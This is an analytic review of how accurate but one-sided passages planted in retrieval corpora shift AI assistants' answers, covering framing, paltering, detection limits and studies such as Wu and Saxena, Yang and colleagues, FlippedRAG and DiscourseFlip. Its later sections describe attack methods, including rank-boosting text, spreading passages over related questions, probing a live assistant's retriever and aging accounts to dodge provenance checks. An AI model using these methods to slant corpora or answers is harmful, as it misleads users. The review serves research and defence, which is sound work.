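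$$\frac{\text{included facts that favour the goal}}{\text{all facts that favour the goal}}-\frac{\text{included facts against the goal}}{\text{all facts against the goal}}$$

If the goal is to reopen the main street to cars, the one-sided passage scores 2/2 − 0/3 = 1, the highest possible value.

A passage can also include every fact and still favour one side. For example, the opponent of the closure could have written: "Takings at the street's 60 shops have fallen by 6%, and traffic on the parallel street has jumped from 5,000 to 6,100 vehicles a day. More people walk on the main street, injuries are down and the air is a little cleaner." The table gives this version's scores on the five JANUS measures, using word counts where the benchmark uses token counts.

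| Measure | What it looks at | Result for this version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of each side's facts that appear | 2/2 − 3/3 = 0 |
| Emphasis | Words for each side | (25 − 17)/(25 + 17) = 0.19 in favour of reopening |
| Ordering | Which side's facts come first | Facts for reopening come first in all six pairs |
| Specificity | Share of the original numbers that are missing | 6 of 10, or 0.6 |
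| Framing | Wording compared with a neutral statement of the same fact | 0.4, if "jumped" and "a little" count as slanted and the rest as neutral |

JANUS reports how much each score changes between the neutral summary and the summary written with a goal. Its specificity measure counts missing numbers without regard to which side they support. Here all six missing numbers support the closure, but the score would be the same if three had supported each side.

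Across 12 model configurations, having a goal hardly affected which facts the summaries included. Summaries written with a goal still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But every configuration used wording that favoured the goal more, and 11 of the 12 placed favourable facts significantly earlier. A detector that looks only for missing facts would miss most of this slant. The result is weaker evidence of how attackers select facts, because the models had only six facts to summarise, while someone writing about a national controversy has to leave out nearly all of them.

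### Equivalent wordings and framing

Two descriptions can give the same information and still lead people to different choices. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

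The statements "the main street's shops lost 6% of their takings" and "the main street's shops kept 94% of their takings" are equivalent. A fact-checker would give both the same verdict, and an omission detector would find no fact in one that the other omits.

Framing usually means more than choosing between equivalent wordings, although de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that most scholars do not share a single definition. They describe news frames as stressing some aspects of reality and pushing others into the background. Unlike equivalent wordings, this emphasis framing gives readers different information, or the same facts with different prominence.

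In Entman's definition, a framed text selects some aspects of a perceived reality and makes them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. An opponent of the closure might define the problem as struggling shops, blame the closure, accuse the council of neglecting small businesses and propose letting the cars back in. The one-sided main-street passage only presents lost takings and diverted traffic as the problem and suggests the cause with the words "since the closure".

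Giannouris and colleagues use "framing" more narrowly than Entman, to mean how a summary words the facts it includes. Under Entman's definition, all five JANUS measures could be part of a frame. A claim that a tool "detects framing" therefore needs a definition of the term.

According to Entman, writers may frame an issue without realizing it, and readers' existing beliefs affect whether the frame influences them. Detecting a frame with a tool therefore does not show that the writer intended to mislead or that anyone was misled.

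Wu and Saxena consider framing and the choice of evidence secondary, arguing that changing how a writer argues for a stance, without changing the stance itself, is unlikely to shift users' beliefs systematically. A small test by Giannouris and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one was written with a goal. They judged that the summary written with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgements for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 7 of 50 for the 25 lowest-scoring pairs. This does not settle the matter, because the annotators judged the impression a summary gave, and the test did not measure changes in belief. Some of the summaries also changed the stance itself by urging the reader to enrol.

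### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. Its best-known example is Bill Clinton's statement in a January 1998 interview that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made this technically true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers inferred that there had never been one.

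They distinguish paltering from two other forms of deception. In another of their examples, a recruiter negotiating with Claire, the only suitable candidate for a job, wants her to think there are others.

| Form of deception | What the recruiter does | Truth of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Lying by omission | Stays silent when Claire remarks that there must be many other qualified candidates | No statement |
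| Paltering | Tells her that more than 100 people applied and ten had interviews | True |
| Lying by commission | Claims that three other people could have the job | False |

A planted passage is always an active statement, so it cannot be a lie by omission in this sense. It can be paltering, but that depends on the writer's purpose as well as the text. An attacker who reports the lost takings and leaves out the fall in injuries to mislead readers is paltering, while a shopkeeper who posts the same words because takings are what he knows about is not.

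One-sided poisoning is also not always paltering. Someone who believes that the closure is a disaster might plant ten accurate passages to change the assistant's answer. That would be poisoning, but not paltering if the writer thought the resulting impression was correct.

In the negotiations that Rogers and colleagues studied, people who paltered, or misled others with true statements, considered it more ethical than lying with false statements. The people they deceived judged the two about equally harshly once they found out.

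### Falsehood, prejudice, advertising and advocacy

*RCMN* (Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding; Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. Yi applied this definition to 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated and identified a main misleading mechanism in 2,052 of them.

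| Main mechanism | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted quantities | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Authentic material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Attribution to the wrong source | 7.5% |

Unsupported inference and omission, which can easily involve only true statements, make up 42% of the total. The shares would probably differ for ordinary web pages, because fact-checkers choose messages that already look doubtful.

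Wu and Saxena distinguish the bias in their planted passages from gender or racial bias, which concerns the treatment of groups of people. The main-street passage mentions no such group, so a test for prejudice would not measure how one-sided it is. The test would catch a passage that insulted elderly drivers, even if that passage took no position on the closure.

Advertising is often one-sided, and it can be entirely true. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, an assistant's answer about cryptocurrency stressed volatility and regulators' warnings before the attack, and the returns of early investors in major coins after it. A company selling coins could make the same claim about returns in an advertisement. Readers of a labelled advertisement know that someone is selling something, but the "soft ads" used in SafeRAG conceal this.

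Honest advocacy is harder to separate from paltering (misleading with true statements) because both aim to persuade. Giannouris and colleagues do not count persuasion as a fault, since a summary can recommend a plan and still present its drawbacks fairly, so they had annotators judge persuasiveness separately from whether a summary was misleading. For the pairs with the highest distortion scores, annotators found the summary written with a goal more likely to prompt action in 40 of 50 judgements and more misleading in 28. So readers can distinguish persuasive writing from misleading writing to some extent, at least when they have the full evidence.

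Yi makes a similar distinction between persuasive and distortive intent. Of the messages labelled misleading, 73% were also labelled "distortive", compared with none of those labelled not misleading. Distortive intent may be a less useful warning sign than this difference suggests. Much of the difference follows from the definitions, because a message has distortive intent only if it steers readers towards an interpretation the evidence does not adequately support.

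Retrieval can also remove the signs that a text is advocacy. Suppose a newspaper prints a letter from the shopkeepers' association under the heading "Letters", with the association's name at the end. If the system splits the letter into chunks, a middle chunk may include neither the heading nor the name. If the generator receives only that chunk, openly labeled advocacy can look like an unsigned report.

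### Three hard cases

The first case is a true statistic with a misleading implication. Yi describes a post that compares changes in the American poverty rate under Presidents Trump and Biden. The figures are accurate, but the comparison implies that one president's policies deserve credit and the other's deserve blame. The post includes too little about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

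Suppose that shop takings across the invented town's region fell by 9% in the year of the closure. The sentence "Since the closure, the takings of the street's 60 shops have fallen by 6%" would be true, but readers could not tell that the street had done better than its surroundings without the regional figure, which it omits. By Yi's definition, the sentence misleads anyone who concludes that the closure hurt the shops. Whether it is paltering depends on what the writer knew and intended.

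Yi's tests suggest that language models can usually tell what a message implies, but have the same difficulty telling whether something important is missing. Five models received each claim with a short description of its context, but without the evidence the fact-checkers had gathered. In 84% to 97% of cases, their account of what a reader would conclude fully matched the reference. They were much worse at identifying omission as the main way a message misled, with F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.46. Their scores for recognising messages that were not misleading were also low, at 0.03 to 0.39, partly because the dataset contained only 63 of them.

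An accurate passage can also mislead by presenting a minority view on a settled question. Suppose that 97 of 100 studies find a food additive harmless and three report harm. An accurate passage about the three studies may be useful to a reader who already has the other 97, but it badly misleads a reader who sees nothing else. Wu and Saxena argue that a strong factual consensus makes it increasingly difficult to write accurate passages that depart far from the mainstream view. That is probably right when the evidence is unanimous, but three real studies would give an attacker enough material for many accurate passages, each describing a different detail.

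Wu and Saxena also use the safety of the HPV vaccine for adolescents as an example. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Before the attack, the assistant's answer describes an established safety record based on extensive trials and monitoring across millions of doses. After the attack, the answer calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts are concerned about reports of persistent fatigue and potential long-term side effects.

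Every part of the later answer could be literally true. People do report health problems after vaccination, whatever the cause, and "some experts" could mean two. Suppose that one adolescent in 1,000 develops persistent fatigue each year, with or without the vaccine. Among a million vaccinated adolescents, about 1,000 would develop it within a year of vaccination by coincidence. Their reports would be genuine without being evidence of harm. The altered answer omits the trials and the monitoring, which a reader needs to judge the reports, and it encourages the reader to infer that the vaccine caused the problems, which the reports alone cannot show.

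Wu and Saxena list vaccine safety among genuinely contested topics, but in this example the answer before the attack calls the vaccine's safety record established. If the evidence largely settles a question, giving both sides equal space is not a remedy, because it would reproduce the attacker's distortion. The example is better described as a misleading answer to a largely settled question.

### The argument against judging passages one at a time

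These distinctions support a general argument about detection:

1. A claim checker flags a passage only if it finds a false claim.
2. A one-sided poisoned passage contains no false claim.
3. The bias lies in the set of passages relative to what else is known.
4. Benign authors write identical passages.
5. There is no agreed neutral mix of passages.

Therefore, nobody can reliably identify one-sided poison by inspecting passages one at a time.

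Claim checkers may not need an explicit falsehood, because they could also check what a passage implies. InFact's smaller questions are meant to do this, and Yi's results suggest that models are good at stating the implication. For the main street, a checker might extract the claim that the closure reduced takings and refute it with the regional figure. The argument that checkers need an explicit falsehood is therefore weak when the implication is factual. But the passage also implies that the street should reopen, which evidence can't prove or disprove in the same way. The checker would also have to find the regional figure outside the passage, so it would no longer be judging the passage on its own.

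Real attackers may also fail to keep false claims out of their passages. WikiCheck did not settle whether Wu and Saxena had kept them out. A writer who slants facts can easily start inventing them. In one JANUS example, a model with the goal of increasing enrolment described an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs as "just $8,900". It then claimed that the plan's restrictions keep premiums low, which none of the supplied facts supported. A fact-checker might catch an unsupported claim like that, but an attacker who proofread the passage might remove it first.

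Some bias is visible in a single sentence, such as the word "just", and not only in the set. The automated judge that Giannouris and colleagues used to assess wording agreed with a manual check on 79 of 100 labels. But the judge also received the original fact, the side it favoured and the goal, none of which an operator would have when screening an unfamiliar passage. An attacker can also avoid loaded words, as the one-sided main-street passage does.

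A set of passages can be one-sided even when no single passage in it is. A report on shop takings need not cover air pollution, and neither need a traffic count on the parallel street. But if the retriever returned five such reports, each on a different drawback of the closure, the generator would receive evidence for only one side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its definition of stance poisoning, in which an attacker adds factually correct but highly one-sided documents to change the distribution of evidence available to the retriever.

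The most important premise is that benign authors write identical passages. If the attacker and the shopkeeper post the same sentence, any detector that reads only the text must give both the same score, and a larger model or better training data cannot change this. Passages that are merely similar may still differ statistically. Wu and Saxena call their planted passages indistinguishable from naturally written text, but their check for stealth was the comparison with WikiCheck, which looks at facts and not at style. A detector for machine-written text might separate their passages from older Wikipedia pages, but it would be less useful on a current corpus, in which many honest authors also write with the help of language models.

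Provenance is stronger evidence because it can differ even when two texts are identical. It includes the account that posted a passage, the date, the edits and what else the account has published. Ten passages about the main street that appear within an hour, all from new accounts, look suspicious whatever they contain. Provenance can therefore reveal an attack that the text does not, but only if the operator keeps the records, and a corpus of scraped pages may have lost most of them. An attacker can also use an old account, and honest campaigners sometimes post in bursts.

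By this argument, a detector cannot reliably identify a truthful but biased passage from its text alone. It might still do so from the passage's history, or from patterns across many planted passages, which an effective attack may need to create.

### The problem of a neutral reference

Judging whether a set of passages leans to one side requires knowing where the middle is. Entman describes a version of this difficulty in opinion polls. If different framings of an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, he considers it futile to try to find the public's real view, because people on opposing sides would have to agree on which framing was the most accurate, fair and complete.

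A retrieval system faces a similar choice when it fills five places. For the main street, at least three mixes have a claim to neutrality:

- Yang and colleagues use a fixed quota of two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral.
- In proportion to the five known facts, there would be three passages for the closure and two against.
- If 60% of residents opposed the closure, matching public opinion would give two for and three against.

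In the food additive example, the fixed quota would give the three studies that report harm as many places as the other 97. Allocating places in proportion to the number of studies on each side would give those three 0.15 of a place, which in practice means none. Neither method seems right for every reader. Counting passages also ignores prominence, since one vivid article can influence readers more than two dull ones.

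Yang and colleagues score each answer as +1 for support, 0 for neutral or −1 for opposition, then average the scores over many questions. They treat an average of zero as balanced, but the average would also be zero if half the answers were firmly in favour and half firmly against, and no user would have received a balanced answer. They see a problem when a system consistently presents one side, not when it gives a single supportive answer. That makes sense for auditing a whole system, but a user who asks only one question may still get a one-sided answer.

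Wu and Saxena have a neat reply to the whole difficulty, which is to define bias as a shift from the unattacked corpus. They use a polarization score (PS), a number calculated from a passage's embedding and meant to represent its stance. If *R* is the set of *k* passages retrieved from the original corpus and *R′* the set retrieved after the attack, the bias in retrieval is

$$B=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d\in R'}\text{PS}(d)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d\in R}\text{PS}(d)$$

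They define the bias in an answer in the same way, as the score after the attack minus the score before it, so nobody has to agree on what neutral means. They see the threat as an outsider covertly changing the mix.

The measured bias depends on the reference point. Suppose passages are labelled +1 if they support the closure, −1 if they oppose it and 0 if they are neutral. Before an attack, the five retrieved passages include three for, one against and one neutral, so their average is 0.4. Two planted passages that oppose the closure then replace two of the supporting ones, and the average falls to −0.4. This is a shift of −0.8 from the original set, but the average is still 0.4 away from zero.

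Oddly, this definition can count an addition as an attack even if it makes the answers more balanced. For example, if a company had filled a corpus with favourable material about its product, a critic who secretly added accurate test results would be attacking it. Wu and Saxena accept this because they consider the direction of the shift irrelevant. They call the change unauthorised as well as covert, but anyone may publish a web page, so it is unclear whose permission the critic would have needed.

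The calculation's main practical limitation is that it needs a clean baseline. Researchers can get one by removing the passages they planted, but the operator of a live assistant has only the corpus as it is now. An older copy may help if it predates the attack, but the operator may not know when the attack began. Legitimate changes to the corpus also shift the average. If the council published a critical report on the closure, the assistant's sources would rightly become more critical, and comparing them with last month's copy would not distinguish this change from an attack.

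An operator without a clean corpus might still be able to estimate a baseline from passages written by a language model. Wu and Saxena had a model write eight passages with different views on each of 452 questions, and compared their average stance with that of the passages retrieved before any attack. The two differed by no more than 0.02 on average, much less than the shifts caused by their attack. However, the retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for a neutral point of view, and the questions were well-known controversies. A corpus of letters to a local council could have a very different average stance, which the model could not estimate without seeing the letters.

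### How honest one-sided passages swamp the alarms

A detector could be very good at finding one-sided passages and still be poor at finding poisoned ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus contains 20,000 passages, of which 100 are planted and one-sided, 3,000 are honest but one-sided, and the rest are neither planted nor one-sided. The detector flags 95% of the one-sided passages, whether planted or honest, and 2% of the others.

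| Group | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, one-sided | 100 | 95 |
| Honest, one-sided | 3,000 | 2,850 |
| Other | 16,900 | 338 |
| Total | 20,000 | 3,283 |

Only 95 of the 3,283 flagged passages, or about 3%, are poison. The detector is good at finding one-sided passages, since about 90% of those it flags are one-sided. Deleting everything it flags would remove nearly all the poison, but also 3,188 benign passages, or 16% of the benign corpus, mostly ones that argue for a position.

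Improving the detector would hardly help. Even if it flagged every one-sided passage and nothing else, it would flag 3,100 passages, and only 100 of these, still about 3%, would be poison. Most of the false alarms here are passages that really are one-sided but aren't poison, whereas those in the earlier example of 2.7 million passages were the detector's mistakes, which a more accurate detector would have reduced.

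The detector's precision depends on how common honest one-sided writing is. It would be about 12% with only 300 such passages in the corpus, and about 1% with 10,000, as there might be in a collection of debate posts and letters. One-sidedness might therefore justify a manual review in a carefully edited reference collection, but it would be almost useless as a signal on a forum.

Provenance, such as the age of the account that posted a passage, could narrow the search. There are about 34 flagged benign passages for each flagged planted one, so narrowing the list until half of it is planted would require evidence about 34 times as common among planted passages as among flagged benign ones. If 80% of the planted passages came from accounts less than a week old, compared with 4% of the flagged benign ones, checking only flagged passages from those accounts would leave 76 planted and about 128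 benign, a precision of 37%. A moderator could read them all in a day or two. The attacker could avoid the check by opening the accounts a few weeks earlier.

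## How far truthful one-sided passages shift answers

A question such as whether the invented town's main street should stay closed has no wrong answer, so researchers measure how far planted passages move the answers towards one side. The two studies that have done this in detail both found substantial shifts, but they used different scales, and only one had people check the planted passages against their sources.

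### Measuring stance with embeddings

The polarization score (PS) that Wu and Saxena use rests on a simple idea. If several texts answer the same question from different viewpoints, the direction in embedding space along which they differ most should run from one side of the debate to the other. The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect several "anchor" passages that answer the question from different viewpoints. In the attack, a language model writes eight of them.
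2. Turn the anchors into embeddings and find the direction along which they are most spread out. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. Measure how far along that direction any other passage lies.

If the matrix **A** holds one anchor's embedding in each row, the direction **u** and the score of a passage *d* are

$$\mathbf{u}=\arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert=1}\text{Var}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}),\qquad \text{PS}(d)=\mathbf{u}\cdot E(d)$$

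For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers and there were four anchors about the main street. One anchor at (4, 3) strongly supports the closure, one at (−4, −3) strongly opposes it, and two at (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) are balanced. The variance of the anchors is 8.18 along the horizontal axis and 4.82 along the vertical one. It is largest, at 12.5, along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which runs through the two strongly worded anchors, so **u** is (0.8, 0.6).

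The one-sided main-street passage might have the embedding (−3, −1). Its PS would be 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3. A council summary of all five facts might have the embedding (1, −0.5) and a PS of 0.5. Real scores are much closer to zero.

Two passages with nearly the same embedding always have nearly the same PS, because their scores cannot differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. Passages with the same PS can still lie well apart, as the two balanced anchors do while both scoring 0, because PS ignores every difference except the one along **u**. The calculation never uses the words "support" and "oppose", so if the anchors differed more in length or style than in viewpoint, PS would measure length or style. The sign is arbitrary, so somebody has to read a few passages to learn which sign means "support".

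To check that PS tracks stance, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate passages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. They compared these ratings with PS using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The latest version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.91 for 350 passages on 50 questions, and an earlier version reported 0.896. Both values are high, but they measure agreement between two automated methods. Wu and Saxena collected no new human ratings, and they leave open how large a shift in PS would have to be before a reader noticed or changed their mind.

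### Measuring stance with a judge

Yang and colleagues use the stance score described earlier, in which a language model labels each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. For a set *Q* of questions, with *v* standing for the label of an answer *a*,

$$s=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}v(a_q),\qquad v\in\{+1,0,-1\}$$

If 50 of 100 answers support a proposal, 13 oppose it and 37 are neutral, the score is +0.37. The score would be the same if 37 supported the proposal and 63 were neutral. Yang and colleagues leave out refusals and blocked answers because counting them as 0 would make a model that often refuses look balanced.

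The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with 45 of 50 reference labels that one of the researchers had reviewed. All 50 labeled answers came from a corpus without planted passages, so the check does not show whether the judge is equally reliable on answers from a corpus that contains them.

A stance score is easier to interpret than PS but coarser. If the town's assistant still recommended the closure but opened with the shops' lost sales, the score would probably not change. PS might reflect the new emphasis, but nobody could tell from the number alone whether the change was large.

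### An attack on 452 questions

Wu and Saxena's main test used 452 open-ended questions and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages, about ten per question. For each question, they chose the two model-written anchors with the highest and lowest PS. A language model then wrote ten new passages imitating each anchor. The researchers planted one, five or ten passages from one side at a time, retrieved five passages, and generated three answers from them.

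The table shows the results without a defence, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the generator. "High" and "low" are the two ends of the PS scale. Shifts are percentages of the average size of the score before the attack, which was 0.044 for retrieved passages and 0.060 for answers.

| Planted passages | End of the scale | Share of the five places | Shift in retrieved passages | Shift in answers |
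|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 19% | 57% | 67% |
| 1 | High | 20% | 75% | 92% |
| 5 | Low | 93% | 257% | 125% |
| 5 | High | 92% | 357% | 203% |
| 10 | Low | 98% | 257% | 132% |
| 10 | High | 97% | 357% | 203% |

When one passage was planted, the retriever selected it almost every time, so it filled close to 20% of the places, the most a single passage can fill. Planting five passages displaced nearly everything else, and the share of places held by relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 64% to 6% or 7%. Planting ten made little further difference because planted passages already filled almost all five places.

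Before the attack, the average answer was 0.060 from zero on the PS scale. Five planted passages moved the answers by about 0.12, a shift of 203% relative to that starting distance, but this does not mean that the answers became three times as biased. The retrieved passages moved by about 0.16. At the low end, the answers moved by about 0.075 and the passages by about 0.11. The answers therefore moved roughly two thirds to three quarters as far as the passages they were based on.

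The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because each planted passage was written to answer the question, while the Wikipedia pages were often long articles on the general subject. A retriever that ranks by similarity will tend to rank the planted passages higher. They would face more competition in a corpus with many direct, well-argued answers from both sides.

The prompt may also have increased the shift. The model was instructed to think critically about the passages and reach its own conclusion. Wu and Saxena describe this instruction as a safeguard that failed, but it also encouraged the model to take a side. If the model had been told to set out the main arguments on both sides, its answers might have shifted less.

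Wu and Saxena repeated the test with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1, using the same retrieved passages. With five planted passages, the answers from all three models moved by similar amounts, 115% to 132% at the low end and 179% to 203% at the high end. With only one planted passage, GPT-4.1's answers moved by 40% and 36%, compared with 67% to 100% for the two smaller models. They conclude that a larger model is not inherently more robust. That fits the results for five planted passages, but GPT-4.1 does seem more robust to a single one.

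### Percentages of a very small number

Wu and Saxena also tested Reddit-Dialogues, in which the system replies to online discussions, and HotpotQA. For HotpotQA, a language model turned some factual questions into open-ended ones, for example by asking how two directors' backgrounds had shaped their films. The percentages for these two datasets are easy to misread, so the last column of the table converts the shifts back into PS units.

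| Dataset | Average size before the attack | Shift with five planted (low, high) | The same in PS units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 0.060 | 125%, 203% | 0.075, 0.122 |
| Reddit-Dialogues | 0.026 | 35%, 31% | 0.009, 0.008 |
| HotpotQA | 0.013 | 454%, 438% | 0.059, 0.057 |

HotpotQA's answers moved less in PS units than those in the main dataset, although the percentage changes make it look by far the most vulnerable. Those percentages are large because the starting value was close to zero. That value is also uncertain by 85%, so it could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.024, which makes the percentages unreliable.

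The small shift on Reddit-Dialogues is probably more informative. That dataset has about 50 ordinary passages per question, so the five planted ones made up a much smaller share of the relevant material.

### When the same score picks the passages and grades the answers

The experiment uses PS both to select the passages that the attacker imitates and to measure whether the attack worked. This could be a problem if PS measures more than stance. For example, if PS also reflects how emotional a text is for some questions, the attacker would choose the most emotional anchor, the model would write emotional imitations, and the generator might copy their tone. PS would then record a shift even if the answer took the same position as before. The comparison with GPT-5.2 makes this less likely, but a correlation of 0.91 for passages doesn't rule it out for answers. Having people or a separate model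 rate the answers before and after the attack would be a more independent test.

It is also unclear whether the planted passages were true. The paper says its prompt guides the model towards accurate text, but the prompt printed in the appendix calls for a persuasive article that matches the example's stance and strength, and does not mention accuracy. WikiCheck could neither confirm nor refute most of the sentences. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive passages without obvious falsehoods can shift answers, but it is weaker evidence that strictly true passages can.

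### Passages that people checked

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) deals with truthfulness more carefully. It covers 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. A language model wrote the 588 planted documents, seven for each side of each topic, from arguments on ProCon, a website that collects the case for and against public policies. Their median length is 66 words.

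Two people checked 252 of these documents, three for each side of each topic. They judged whether the supplied sources supported every verifiable claim and whether the document took the intended side. After reviewing the doubtful cases and settling disagreements, they passed all 252. Since none failed, the failure rate in the rest is unlikely to be much above 1%.

The check compares each document only with its sources, so it can't show that the document's claims are true. One planted document, for example, claims that expert consensus condemns online voting. It passes if its source makes the same claim, even if experts don't agree. "Faithful to published arguments" therefore describes these documents better than "true".

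The researchers planted two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all on one side. They express the dose as a share of the ProCon documents on each topic, averaged over the topics. The planted documents made up at most 18.9% of that material and about 0.6% of the whole collection. The table shows the stance scores with Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator and no defence.

| Planted share of the topic's ProCon documents | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
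|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

In both directions, the shift grew each time the share of planted passages increased. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single figure in the table.

Yang and colleagues test whether each score differs from 0, but an attack's effect is better measured against the score without planted documents, which was +0.043. From that baseline, the largest dose moved the score by 0.33 in favour and 0.37 against. A shift of 0.33 equals 33 in every 100 answers moving one step, for example from neutral to supporting, or about 17 switching sides completely. The smallest dose in favour moved the score by 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting score, 0.014 to 0.215, includes the unpoisoned score, so this shift could be due to chance.

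The shift was easy to measure even though, on average, most of the documents that reached the generator were not planted. At the largest dose, an average of 1.7 of the five documents were planted when the attack favoured the proposal, and 1.4 when it opposed it. The figure was much higher, about 4.6, in Wu and Saxena's test with five planted passages.

Four other generators gave scores between +0.318 and +0.495 under the largest dose in favour, and between −0.095 and −0.424 under the largest dose against. The weakest result, −0.095, came from Gemma 4 31B.

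The prompt in this test also favours the attacker. It required the generator to use only the retrieved documents, to answer in three to five sentences, and not to refuse or call the documents insufficient. The generator could not rely on what it already knew or warn the user that most of its sources took the same side. The study also covers only English, one retriever, and documents of similar length written by a language model.

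### Other attacks on opinions

Papers sometimes cite several other attacks meant to shift opinions as evidence about truthful passages, but most of these attacks do not require the planted text to be true.

The closest related work is a mode of BadRAG, a 2024 attack, that presents selected facts to influence the sentiment or stance of an answer. As Yang and colleagues describe it, BadRAG plants passages that the retriever selects when a question contains a particular trigger. The selective mode calls for real facts, but because the attack depends on the trigger, it doesn't test how ordinary one-sided documents affect answers to ordinary questions.

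*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took existing ProCon passages that favoured the attacker's side and added machine-generated text to raise their ranking. The attacker altered three to ten passages per topic, and the retriever passed three passages to the generator. With Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Vicuna 13B as generators, the attack flipped the answer's opinion in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. The average shift was about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2. This scale is as wide as the one from −1 to +1, so the shift is of the same order as those in Yang and colleagues' study.

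These rates come from only 30 topics, so a success rate of 53% means 16 topics, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Some attacks also moved the answer away from the attacker's side. The passages were arguments that people had published, but the attack as defined requires only that a passage support the attacker's side, so it would work the same way with a false passage.

Topic-FlipRAG extends the method to a group of related questions on one topic. It edits documents and adds text that makes the retriever more likely to select them. Yang and colleagues contrast it with their own attack, which uses source-based documents without such added text.

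*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack spread across related questions. An attacker who wants to change views on whether there is an AI bubble might leave that question alone and plant passages on Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. Each answer can look reasonable even though the answers together lean one way. An operator who watches only the most sensitive question would probably miss the attack. The researchers report that it needs about 7 planted documents to affect 100 questions, compared with about 24 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for FlippedRAG.

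The DiscourseFlip paper describes its material as natural language and real factual evidence. Its formal definition of the attack limits the number of documents and the amount of added text, but does not require the text to be true. The table compares the attacks on this point.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Role of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Saxena | Persuasive articles by a language model | Stated aim; WikiCheck settled fewer than a third of the sentences |
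| Yang and colleagues | Short documents based on published arguments | Required; people checked 252 of 588 against sources |
| BadRAG, selective mode | Selected facts, retrieved by a trigger | Part of the design |
| FlippedRAG | Published arguments with extra text to raise their ranking | Not part of the definition |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Edited documents with extra text to raise their ranking | Not part of the method as Yang and colleagues describe it |
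| DiscourseFlip | Passages spread over many related questions | Claimed, but not part of the formal definition |

Therefore, only Yang and colleagues' results directly measure how accurate but one-sided documents affect answers. The other studies show that attackers can shift the opinions in answers, and some show that they can do so with few resources.

### Effects on readers

A slanted answer matters mainly if it changes what someone believes or does. Wu and Saxena did not test for such changes, and Yang and colleagues measured only the answers.

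FlippedRAG and DiscourseFlip both included user studies. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the FlippedRAG attack caused a 20% shift in "user cognition", but they do not define the term there. In the DiscourseFlip study, Gong and colleagues report that 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's side, with an average change of 24%. More than 85% of participants either saw no manipulation or misidentified its target.

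The 51% figure is hard to interpret without a control group. People's stated opinions vary a little from one questionnaire to the next, and reading any answer on the subject may change them. If nearly everyone's rating moved slightly in a random direction, about half would move the attacker's way. The relevant figure is the difference between people who read attacked answers and people who read ordinary ones, which the summary in the paper's introduction does not include.

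The 85% combines people who saw nothing wrong with people who suspected manipulation but named the wrong target. The first group would never report the answer, but the second might well report it, and an operator who investigated could still find the planted passages.

These studies show that manipulated answers can influence readers. But neither attack required its passages to be true, so the studies don't isolate the effect of selecting true passages that favor one side, and the size of that effect on readers remains unmeasured.

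### From the laboratory to deployed assistants

Neither of the two main studies reports a case of one-sided poisoning in a deployed assistant. Wu and Saxena ran all their experiments in a closed local environment, and Yang and colleagues built their own collection. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking reached deployed assistants, but it was false.

In one test on a live product, in March 2025, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT with web search to reproduce the text it had retrieved, and it did so word for word. An attacker could use such copies to learn what the retriever prefers, which makes an attack more practical. Chen and colleagues did not try to change anyone's opinions in this test.

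A real case would also be hard to recognise, because ordinary marketing can slant an assistant's answer in the same way as a covert operation.

### Should answers follow the evidence?

RAG is meant to make answers follow the documents. An assistant that ignored four new reports of losses at the main street's shops would be useless. On this view, the shifts in these experiments are not failures. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They observe that the more faithfully a model follows its documents, the more of their slant it passes on, and that a one-sided answer can score well on standard tests of faithfulness.

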